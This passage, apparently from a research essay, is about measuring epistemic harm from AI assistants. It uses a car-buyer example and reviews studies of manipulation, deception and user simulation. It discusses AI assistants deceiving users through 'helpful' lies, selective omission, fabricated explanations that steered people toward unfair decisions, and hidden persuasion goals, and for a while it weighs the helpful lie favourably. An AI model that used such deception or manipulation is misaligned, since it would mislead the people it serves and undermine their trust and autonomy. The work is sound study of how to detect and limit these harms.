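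Success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another. In one of the paper's examples, two models of a disease fit all the data on a treatment equally well but recommend opposite decisions for patients who also take a drug that changes blood pressure.

The assistant's own credence still helps detect insincerity. If the assistant thinks a fault is likely but says "clear", it is trying to give the buyer a belief it doesn't share. But a sincere assistant can damage a buyer's beliefs just as much as an insincere one.

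### Contested and evaluative questions

Some questions have no agreed answer, and some may have no true answer. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as its main example of misinformation. It cites about one reported death after vaccination for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. These deaths may have had other causes, but the paper accepts that vaccines might have contributed to some of them. It calls the phrase misleading because describing vaccines this way holds them to a much higher standard of safety than people usually apply to other things.

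An evaluator can score a user's credence that the vaccine causes more than a certain number of deaths per million doses. Calling the vaccine a "killer" also expresses a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a scoring rule can't determine. One option is to score only the factual claims that bear on the judgement. This will miss some of what matters to people, but scoring the judgement itself would count users as harmed whenever they came to disagree with the evaluator's values.

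The halfway rule helps somewhat when the facts are contested. Suppose experts' estimates of the fault rate range from 0.15 to 0.4. All of these are above 0.126, so the experts would all agree that the buyer who moved from 0.2 to 0.053 was harmed, though they would disagree about how much. If the estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, the experts would disagree about whether the buyer was harmed at all. An evaluator could then report that the result is disputed instead of choosing one expert.

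### Can a central judge certify itself?

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes a more general objection to any central authority that decides what counts as misinformation. To know that the claims it rejects are false, we need to know that its method is reliable, but to know that, we need to know that the rejected claims are false. The justification is circular unless we can check one or the other independently. A measure of epistemic harm needs a standard of truth, so it faces the same objection.

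Independent access to the truth is sometimes possible. A garage can open the gearbox and see whether a part is broken without trusting the assistant or the evaluator. The paper accepts that tests can improve a system, but points out that developers can test only a small sample of its decisions, which may reveal little about the rest. The objection is therefore weak for gearboxes but much stronger for political questions, where outcomes rarely settle who was right.

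Another reply is to rely on open debate. The paper applies its own objection here too, since debate can favour attractive falsehoods, and the public may have no better way of knowing when that has happened. It instead recommends relying on many human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and civil society groups, who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another. AI would be one more intermediary, with no special authority.

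This arrangement makes it less likely that one undetected error will spread everywhere. But the reasoning is still partly circular, because the paper says only that it is "plausible to presume" that specialisation tends to produce good intermediaries. A network of people who disagree also doesn't give a developer a single number for scoring an assistant. It could still provide the range of estimates that the halfway rule needs, and a way to challenge the developer's chosen standard.

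Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want AI systems to earn trust by demonstrating competence and making falsifiable claims. They also want technical records of where information came from, which may matter for the standard of truth too. They cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. If an assistant's mistakes enter the sources that evaluators consult, those sources will match the assistant's answers without being independent evidence that the answers are right.

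## Does it matter how a user is brought to a true belief?

Suppose a car buyer gives evidence half its due weight by taking the square root of every likelihood ratio. A mechanic's warning, honestly reported, has a ratio of 8, but the buyer treats it as about 2.8, so their credence in a fault rises from 0.2 to only 0.41 instead of 0.667. To bring the buyer to 0.667, the assistant must present the warning as if its ratio were 64, because the square root of 64 is 8. It could do this by lying about how often the mechanic wrongly warns about a sound car, saying 1 time in 80 when the true rate is 1 in 10.

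The lie is better than the honest report when judged by expected loss. If the assistant exaggerates each "clear" to match, the buyer's expected Brier score is 0.091, compared with 0.109 for the honest report. The lie can also save the buyer money. If a faulty car is worth −1,000, a buyer should refuse any car that is more likely than not to be faulty. After an honest warning, this buyer's credence that the car is faulty is only 0.41, so they buy it and lose 333 on average.

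The approval depends on the assistant correctly judging how much weight the buyer gives evidence. Someone who gives evidence its full weight would move to 0.941, as if they had counted the report twice, and their expected score would worsen by 0.019. An assistant that exaggerated to everyone would do good on average only if more than 53% of its users gave evidence half weight. If the buyer learns that "1 in 80" means 1 in 10, the lie stops working and they go back to 0.41. The lie also leaves the buyer with a false belief about the mechanic, which could matter the next time they need one.

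Expected loss can in principle count all of these bad effects. It is harder to say whether anything is wrong with the lie if the assistant is right about the buyer, the buyer never finds out, and the mechanic never comes up again.

### Overstated advice can make people more accurate

Real people underuse good advice, as the ChatBench data showed. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether overstating the advice would help. They gave participants yes-or-no questions in four tasks, such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice, and could then move the slider. Depending on the task, people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, and the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. Yet participants moved the slider only about half the time.

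The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to search for the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. In the model, overstating the confidence worked best. In new experiments, people who saw the overstated advice became more accurate than people who saw the original. Among British participants, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for recognising cities.

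The advice was better than the participants' own answers in every task, so anything that made them follow it more would probably have raised their accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues also report that participants became more confident in the right answers, but the gain in accuracy is better evidence because the researchers measured confidence with a linear score, which has the same flaw as plain distance from the truth. They agree that their system can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

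### Changing what people see

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, had already turned the idea into a general algorithm. It helps people who are steering a vehicle or finding their way, and who may misread what they see. At each moment it takes three steps:

1. The assistant works out its own beliefs about the situation from its sensors.
2. For each thing it could show the user, it predicts what the user would then believe.
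3. It shows whatever minimises the KL divergence from its own beliefs to the user's predicted beliefs.

The prediction comes from a user model. The algorithm can learn this model by looking for a way of forming beliefs that would make the user's past actions sensible. With the right model of the half-weight buyer, the algorithm would choose the ratio of 64.

Twelve people tried the algorithm on four tasks:

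| Task | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a digit from one row of pixels at a time | Chose the most informative rows | 74.2% right, against 71.7% with random rows |
| Driving with a delayed video feed | Replaced old images with predictions of the current one | Drivers stayed on the road more |
| Navigating from descriptions of nearby objects | Mentioned only distinctive objects that were on the user's map | Users reached the goal sooner |
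| Landing a spacecraft in a video game | Exaggerated the tilt shown on an indicator | Players kept the craft more level |

The spacecraft is the closest match to the lying assistant. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, and the algorithm inferred that they underestimated small tilts. It calculated the distortion in each player's judgement and applied the reverse distortion to the indicator. Everyone played without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although performance rose sharply when the help began. Reddy and colleagues also point out that they measured people's performance, not their beliefs. Only their simulated users gave direct evidence of more accurate beliefs.

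The algorithm's objective does not distinguish between choosing which pixels to reveal, which seems harmless, and showing a false instrument reading, which does not. Reddy and colleagues describe the method as a way to "trick" people into the correct estimate. They also mention an honest way to correct a similar error, the warning engraved on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear. The warning helps drivers interpret the image without changing it.

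Later systems have moved from correcting beliefs to helping with the task. The assistant in *MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) plans its messages to improve a driver's results while saying as little as possible. In fog, it points out a car that is braking ahead but does not mention one that makes no difference to the driver. In a driving simulator, 21 people had fewer collisions with its help. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that stays silent about a person's false belief until it hinders what they are doing. When a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

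A method for improving people's decisions can also make them worse. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a neural network to predict how people respond to an AI system's recommendation and explanation. The explanation was a set of scores for how much each fact contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that the person would make a target decision. The adjusted scores had to support the AI's recommendation, but they did not reflect how the AI had reached it.

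When the researchers aimed for accurate decisions, the invented explanations made people more accurate than genuine ones did in three of four tasks. When they aimed for unfair decisions, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, people's decisions became more unfair in most tasks. In both experiments, people rated the invented explanations as no less transparent or useful than genuine ones. Judged by expected loss, the first use is good and the second is bad, but the people given the explanations can't tell which they are getting.

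### Does the influence go around a person's reasoning?

An alternative is to judge how an assistant influences people as well as what they end up believing. A good definition should also handle true statements that mislead, the opposite of the helpful lie. In the earlier example, one mechanic gives a car a "warning" and another gives it a "clear", and the correct credence is 0.308. If the assistant mentions only the "clear", the credence of a naive buyer who gives evidence its full weight drops to 0.053. For cars like this one, the expected Brier score is 0.213 if the assistant shares both reports, 0.225 if it says nothing, and 0.278 if it mentions only the "clear".

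(Averaged over all cars, an assistant that passes on a "clear" whenever there is one scores 0.085, still better than silence at 0.160. The harm from its selectiveness appears only in comparison with passing on both reports, which scores 0.060.)

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper treats this as a harm in itself, called process harm, and classes any damage to the person's beliefs or decisions separately as outcome harm.

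Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side, and rated their view again. Afterwards they could act on that view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal of pushing the participant in one direction. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

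Another language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally, and both were more effective than the cards. On health, however, only the version instructed to manipulate reversed more people's views than the cards did.

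Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief, and maligning outsiders correlated with more, although the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. So counting tactics is a poor way to predict how people's beliefs will change. The experiment also doesn't show whether people's beliefs got worse, because it measured movement toward the model's hidden goal, not away from the truth.

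By this definition, the lie about the mechanic is manipulation because it misrepresents the evidence, even though it uses none of the eight tactics. The lone "clear" report is harder to classify because it gives the buyer a real reason, and the buyer reasons correctly from it. It counts as manipulation only if leaving out the other report misrepresents the evidence.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that bypassing someone's reasoning is the wrong test for manipulation. People often accept what a credible person tells them without conscious deliberation, and this is not manipulation. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing reason. Klenk proposes instead that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but its method was not chosen to reveal reasons. A recommender system that picks videos to hold people's attention is manipulative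 in this sense even if nobody intends to trick anyone.

This test catches both of the car cases. The assistant chooses "1 in 80" because the number produces the right credence, and it chooses the lone "clear" because that pleases the buyer or sells the car. It isn't trying to show the buyer what the evidence supports in either case. But the test gives only a yes or no, not an amount, and it requires someone to decide why a trained model chose its words, which may be harder than measuring the words' effect on the user.

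### Is it deception?

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) defines deception using structural causal games. These are diagrams of how chance events, agents' decisions and their payoffs affect one another. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if:

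- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
- the listener believes the claim, and it is false; and
- the speaker does not believe it.

Belief and intention can both be defined by behaviour. Someone believes a claim if they act as if they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had seen that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would make it willing to change its policy. In one example, a defender is strong 90% of the time. When weak, it would rather retreat, but it stands its ground so that its opponent will think it is strong and not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat. Under these definitions, it deceives the opponent without making any statement.

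In the helpful lie, the buyer's credence about the gearbox is correct, but the assistant may still deceive them about the mechanic. Whether the lie counts as deception depends on how much a faulty car is worth, which is the same weakness that judging harm by a single decision has. If a faulty car is worth −1,000, the false error rate makes the buyer refuse a car they would otherwise have bought, so all three conditions hold. If it is worth −3,000, as in the original example, the buyer would refuse at 0.41 anyway. They would act the same if they knew the real error rate, so they don't count as believing the false one, and the lie is not deception.

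The lone "clear" is deception if the assistant wants the buyer to purchase the car. The buyer acts as if no mechanic had found a problem, which the assistant knows is false. But if the assistant says "clear" only because training has made it agreeable, and does not care whether the buyer purchases the car, the first condition fails, even though the buyer's beliefs are just as bad.

Some definitions of deception would excuse the helpful lie. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, Emmons explains deception as causing a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The lying assistant could reply that it was pursuing the truth about the gearbox. *a criteron for deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leaves out intention. It defines a statement as deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised by the truth as the speaker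 understands it. Expected surprise is the listener's expected log loss, calculated with the speaker's credences. By this criterion, the lone "clear" is deceptive and the helpful lie is not, unless the lie adds more surprise about the mechanic than it removes about the gearbox.

Another LessWrong post, *formalizing deception 1*, imagines an all-knowing observer at a police interrogation who wants the officer to reach the right verdict. A piece of evidence is deceptive if the observer would rather the officer decided without it. An innocent suspect's admission that he was the last person to see the victim can therefore count as deceptive, while his false alibi does not. A commenter objects that someone might reasonably want never to hear a lie, even one that would make their beliefs more accurate, and that the definition cannot account for this preference. Expected loss cannot account for it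 either. If the buyer has this preference, the lie wrongs them even if it makes their beliefs more accurate.

### Distance from the ideal conclusion

An evaluator could also compare the user's credence with the credence an ideal observer would form from the same evidence, rather than with the truth. This seems to fit the idea that beliefs should be justified as well as accurate. But "the same evidence" could mean what the assistant told the user, that plus its policy for choosing messages, or everything the assistant knew. The table gives the ideal credence under each reading, with the squared gap from the buyer's actual credence in brackets.

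| What the ideal observer has | Helpful lie (buyer at 0.667) | Lone "clear" (buyer at 0.053) |
|---|---|---|
| The message, taken at face value | 0.941 (0.075) | 0.053 (0) |
| The message and the assistant's policy | 0.667 (0) | 0.083 (0.001) |
| All the assistant's evidence | 0.667 (0) | 0.308 (0.065) |

No observer in the table objects strongly to both cases. An observer who takes the message at face value would be nearly certain of a fault after the lie, and so would judge the buyer's correct credence to be mistaken, but would find nothing wrong with the lone "clear". An observer with all the evidence detects the omission but agrees with the credence that the lie produced. An observer who knows the assistant's policy barely objects to either case, because a "clear" from an assistant that looks for one is still fairly good evidence.

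Another problem with the face-value version is that it can penalise an honest warning. Before the assistant speaks, the buyer and the ideal observer agree on 0.2. After an honest warning, the half-weight buyer is at 0.41 and the observer at 0.667, a squared gap of 0.064. An assistant that minimised this gap would say nothing, because people can't misuse evidence they don't have. In the formula of Amin and colleagues, the gap is the penalty for imperfect reasoning, without the value of the information that the formula sets against it. The gap may be useful for finding out how well people reason, but it is not a good measure of how an assistant affects them.

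### Minimising loss under a rule of honesty

A more promising approach is to keep expected loss as the measure but restrict what the assistant may do to improve it:

choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, among policies that never state a falsehood or overstate the evidence

The rule excludes the lie about the mechanic. It allows the lone "clear", which is true, but the loss ranks it below passing on both reports, which is also honest and leaves the buyer with better credences. Together, the rule and the loss give a sensible answer in both cases, and the rule doesn't have to specify which omissions are misleading.

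Honesty leaves the half-weight buyer worse off. If nothing honest raises their probability above 0.41, their expected Brier score is 0.017 worse than it would be after the lie. If a faulty car is worth −1,000, they lose an average of 80 per car by buying those with warnings. But honesty protects a buyer who gives evidence its full weight from overreacting to the lie, and it lets everyone rely on what the assistant says about mechanics.

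Less is lost if honest methods can achieve some of the same results. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that doctors with low trust in an AI assistant rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. The researchers kept the assistant's recommendation and stated confidence the same, but added reasons to think it was right when trust was low and reasons to think it was wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across doctors and members of the public answering science questions. The reasons are still selected to influence people, but the rule permits this because it makes their decisions more accurate.

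Showing people the evidence may be safer than trying to steer them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts. When people saw only search results and the evidence the assistant had found, they were right 79.3% of the time in cases the assistant judged correctly, up from 61.5% without its help. In cases it got wrong, they did no worse than without its help. The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the assistant was right also lowered it most when the assistant was wrong.

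However, a rule about statements leaves loopholes. If the half-weight buyer mistakes a repeated message for new evidence, the assistant can make up for their underreaction by giving the honest warning twice, which brings them to 0.667 without saying anything false. But the buyer now thinks that two reports agree when there is only one, which is much like being wrong about the mechanic.

An assistant could also change a user's self-confidence without changing the evidence the user sees. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes lowering people's self-confidence when they would wrongly ignore advice and raising it when they would wrongly accept it. It estimates that perfect control over self-confidence would improve performance by 47.6% in the first situation and 51.6% in the second. An assistant might do this without saying anything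 false about the question, but Akbulut and colleagues count making people doubt their own perception as one of eight manipulative tactics.

Tightening the rule soon excludes too much. A rule against any message that the assistant expects to create a false belief could exclude the correct total that led the buyer with the repair quotes further from the true cost of the brakes. A ban on influencing people at all would exclude even more. Sahbane and colleagues tried a version of this ban, in which training ignores any effect that an agent has on another player's decision. An agent trained this way has no reason to deceive or teach the other player. It learned nothing in a game where it could earn something only by helping the other player guess a number.

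An alternative called shielding is close to minimising loss under a rule of honesty. The agent starts with a policy known to be honest and adopts a more rewarding one only if a check finds no deception in any possible situation. In the guessing game, the agent learned to report the number truthfully and gave up the extra reward it could have earned by lying one time in ten. The method needs an honest policy to start from and a set of situations small enough to check. The game has only six situations, but an assistant that talks to people about anything they like would not easily meet either condition.

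## How can a user's beliefs and biases be estimated?

In the car example, the buyer's beliefs are given. Nobody can observe a real user's credence, so an evaluator has to ask for it, infer it from what the user does, or have a language model guess it.

### Asking before and after a conversation

The simplest method is to ask people what they believe, let them talk to an assistant, and ask again. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, did this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to build a dataset called PUPPET. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the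 statement again. The model had a harmful hidden aim, such as a commercial one, for some participants, a hidden aim meant to benefit them for others, and no hidden aim for the rest. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction.

Calculating harm from such ratings requires assuming that a slider position is a credence. This is doubtful for the investing statement. Someone who rates it at 70 probably means that they mostly agree, not that it has a 70% chance of being true, and no later event will show whether it is true. A proper score needs a claim that can turn out true or false and a question about how probable that claim is.

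The first rating can also depend on what people did just before it. In an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, participants explained the evidence for their belief, rated the belief, and then discussed it with an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that explaining a belief can expose gaps in one's understanding, which could change the first rating and therefore the measured effect. It tests this by asking some participants to rate their belief before explaining it.

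Ratings also vary at random. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy questions with language models, and their views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for US politics and 1.30 for AI policy. These averages ignore direction, so they count random variation as change. Researchers can measure that variation with a control group. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the two ratings from people who didn't talk to an AI had a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that random variation was small, although people may have remembered their first answer.

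Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can miss changes during it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after each of the AI's messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back, so a final rating would understate how far their beliefs had shifted halfway through. But repeatedly asking people for their opinion may itself affect it.

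### What choices reveal

An evaluator could instead watch what people do. At the original prices, a buyer purchases the car if their credence in a fault is below 0.25, so a purchase shows only that it is below 0.25. Changing the price reveals more. If the price rises by d, a buyer with credence c expects to gain

1,000 − 4,000c − d

A buyer who stops buying when d reaches 200 therefore has a credence of 0.2.

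This works only if the evaluator knows what the buyer wants. Suppose a buyer with a credence of 0.2 minds losses twice as much as they enjoy equal gains. They will refuse the car until the price falls by 333. An evaluator who doesn't know about the dislike of losses will conclude that the buyer's credence is 0.333.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents a method that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, but says that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) says that an evaluator can't tell from someone's choices whether their beliefs are correct without also observing the facts.

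Choices and ratings can also rank assistants' influence differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Across models and persuasion strategies, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. An evaluator who used only ratings could therefore miss the assistant that most changed what people did.

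### How far do people move, compared with Bayes' rule?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task, with ten questions each. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. After each question, participants saw the right answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

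To apply Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their initial belief. They therefore asked what the person would believe if the assistant's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Suppose someone says 60% now, 65% after a right answer and 52.5% after a wrong one. A Bayesian would give these numbers after seeing the equivalent of 7 earlier answers, 60% of them right. If n₀ is this number of imagined answers, then after the assistant's answer number t,

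Bayesian step = (outcome − current Bayesian belief)/(n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this person, a right first answer gives a step of (1 − 0.6)/8 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule required. This estimate uses only the people whose answers to the "what if" questions passed the strictest consistency checks, which left 3,430 updates from 7,200 questions. Looser checks gave figures between 0.47 and 0.49. The first Bayesian step is the change that the person predicted for themselves, so the shortfall may partly reflect people changing their beliefs less than they predicted. Random errors in those predictions could also push the estimate below 1.

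Beliefs about the assistant also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with 10 points more faith in the assistant began the next with about 3 points more. Biswas and colleagues consider any carryover irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same system did all three tasks, and a good record on one is some evidence about another. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a user starts each conversation with the same view of the assistant.

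The experiment also shows why reliance is hard to interpret. People were more likely to let the assistant answer if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in their own ability. Someone who hands over a question may do so because they think the assistant is accurate or because they doubt their own ability.

### Inferring a bias from behaviour

To predict how a user will react to a new message, an evaluator needs to know both what the user believes now and how they update their beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, estimate how quickly someone forgets by watching them move through a T-shaped maze. The user has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and go to the matching arm at the top. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has probability θ of vanishing. The user then chooses the best move given what they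 still remember.

The observer knows the maze and sees what the user sees and does, but can't see their memory. It estimates θ in four steps:

1. Start with a range of possible values of θ, all equally likely.
2. For each value, simulate many versions of what the user might now remember.
3. Calculate what a user with each memory would believe, and how likely they would be to make the move they actually made.
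4. Give more weight to the values of θ that made this move likely, and repeat after the next move.

A user who goes back to look at the object again, for example, probably has a poor memory. In one run the true value was 0.4, and for a while the method could not distinguish it from 0.6 because both values lead to similar moves. Across all runs, the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to remind moderately forgetful users and to give direct instructions to those who forgot almost immediately.

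All of these users were simulated to forget in exactly the way the method assumed, so it is not surprising that the method worked. A real person might go back to look again because they are careful rather than forgetful.

The same problem arises with stated beliefs, as Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, explains. Suppose someone is guessing the share of red balls in an urn, and their starting belief is worth 16 earlier draws, 8 red and 8 blue. They then see 8 red and 2 blue. By Bayes' rule, their best guess should be 16/26, or 62%. Two different biases both raise it to 67%:

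- Counting each new draw twice gives (8 + 16)/(16 + 20) = 24/36.
- Giving the earlier draws half their proper weight gives (4 + 8)/(8 + 10) = 12/18.

These two people have the same best guess but differ in how certain they are. The first person's beliefs carry as much weight as 36 draws and the second's only as much as 18, so the second should consider a wider range of shares plausible. Gonzalez-Fernandez therefore asked people in a laboratory experiment how likely they thought each possible share was, instead of asking for a single number.

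Using a model that included only two biases, overreaction to new draws and neglect of earlier information, Gonzalez-Fernandez found both in the group as a whole. When the model also included other biases, such as reading too much into streaks, the evidence of overreaction disappeared, but the evidence of neglect remained. Among individuals, the most common bias was reading too much into streaks. An estimate of one bias therefore depends on which others the model includes.

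### Letting a language model predict the change

A language model can guess people's beliefs without asking them anything. Shen and colleagues gave four models the PUPPET conversations, the statement, and each person's first rating, and asked the models to predict the second rating.

| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual change | Average size of error | Average error, with direction |
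|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the conversations contain some information about how people's beliefs will change. But beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 16 points. Only GPT-4o did clearly better than that. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

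GPT-4o's predicted ratings were slightly too low on average, while those of Llama and Gemini were too high. Shen and colleagues interpret this as underestimating or overestimating how much people change their minds. This holds only if people's ratings tended to rise, because a prediction that is too low exaggerates the change for anyone whose rating fell. Telling the models about each person's background and personality did not consistently improve their predictions. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the assistant had a harmful aim and tailored its messages to the user. All four models did worst when the assistant had a good aim and tailored its messages.

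Tools for detecting manipulation were much less useful for this purpose. Of the nine scores Shen and colleagues tested, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was only 0.14.

Other evidence gives reason for caution about measures such as belief misalignment, which use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared language models' judgments of which replies on an online forum would change people's views with what those people reported. The two agreed only slightly, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. New information and assertive language influenced people more than they influenced the models, which gave more weight to formatting and to staying on topic.

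### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

There is good evidence that some language models overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. By the simplest standard, a perfectly rational gambler always picks the option with the higher expected value. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

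People make the same mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o used others' choices to infer what they wanted, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences. A simulated user could therefore seem realistic to human judges because it behaves as they expect people to.

More capable models won't necessarily solve this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models reproduce the direction of human errors in business forecasts but make smaller errors on average. The evidence on gambles is more mixed, since *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested had risk preferences similar to people's.

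If a simulated user reasons better than real users, it will miss harms that come from bad reasoning, such as counting one report twice.

### How closely do simulated users match real ones?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too polite and volunteered too much information. The assistant completed 63.6% of its tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and in a small test, prompting one of them to act more like a person lowered its score.

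Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had endorsed or challenged a user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. After an endorsement, real users disputed 7% of the chatbot's correct statements and 12% of its incorrect ones, while a simulator based on a GPT model disputed 16% and 58%. A sycophantic assistant tested with this simulator would look much safer than it is, because the simulator often rejects false endorsements that real people accept.

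Huang also found that real users pushed back more often against challenges (20.5%) than against endorsements (8.2%), while this simulator pushed back equally often against both (27.1%). Three other simulators, one based on GPT and two on Claude, were close to real users in this respect, so evaluators need to test each simulator separately.

A simulator that writes like a user may not model the user's beliefs accurately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write replies that a judge couldn't tell from the real user's. When people had to pick the real reply from a pair, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit threads. But this test doesn't show whether the simulator's views would change when the real user's would.

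Moore and colleagues give their user simulator explicit credences in a claim and several related beliefs. The simulator splits each message into separate arguments, adjusts the relevant credences for each one, and then has a language model write a reply that fits them. Another language model rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked. The simulator scored 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model playing the user. The reliability of these ratings depends on how accurately the judge model represents the way people change their minds. The choice of simulator also affected the results. A simple persuader moved beliefs in the intended direction on the ordinary simulator (+0.076) but in the opposite direction on Moore and colleagues' simulator (−0.069).

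*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A persuader got similar scores with participants and with simulated users based on their profiles. But a language model again did the scoring, and similar averages can hide large errors about individuals.

### How an error in the user model changes the measured harm

Suppose an evaluator sees a buyer's credence in a fault rise from 0.2 to 0.41 after an honest "warning". The buyer may be giving the evidence half weight, but a buyer who gave it full weight and clung too firmly to their prior would react in the same way. In Grether's formula, where α is the weight on the prior and β is the weight on the evidence, the first buyer has α = 1 and β = ½, and the second has α = 1.75 and β = 1. Both buyers end up with odds of 0.71.

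The two buyers react very differently when a sycophantic assistant says "clear" about every car. The table shows the harm to them and three other buyers, measured by the Brier score and compared with the assistant saying nothing.

| User model | Credence after "clear" | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the assistant's policy | 0.200 | 0 |
| Naive, moves halfway | 0.126 | 0.005 |
| Naive, gives evidence half weight | 0.105 | 0.009 |
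| Naive, follows Bayes' rule | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Naive, clings to the prior | 0.019 | 0.033 |

An evaluator who wrongly assumed that the buyer gave evidence half weight would report about a quarter of the actual harm to the buyer who clings to the prior. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people moved their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If real buyers do the same, the naive Bayesian model overstates the harm about fourfold. However, that experiment measured beliefs about an AI's accuracy, and people may react differently to news about a car.

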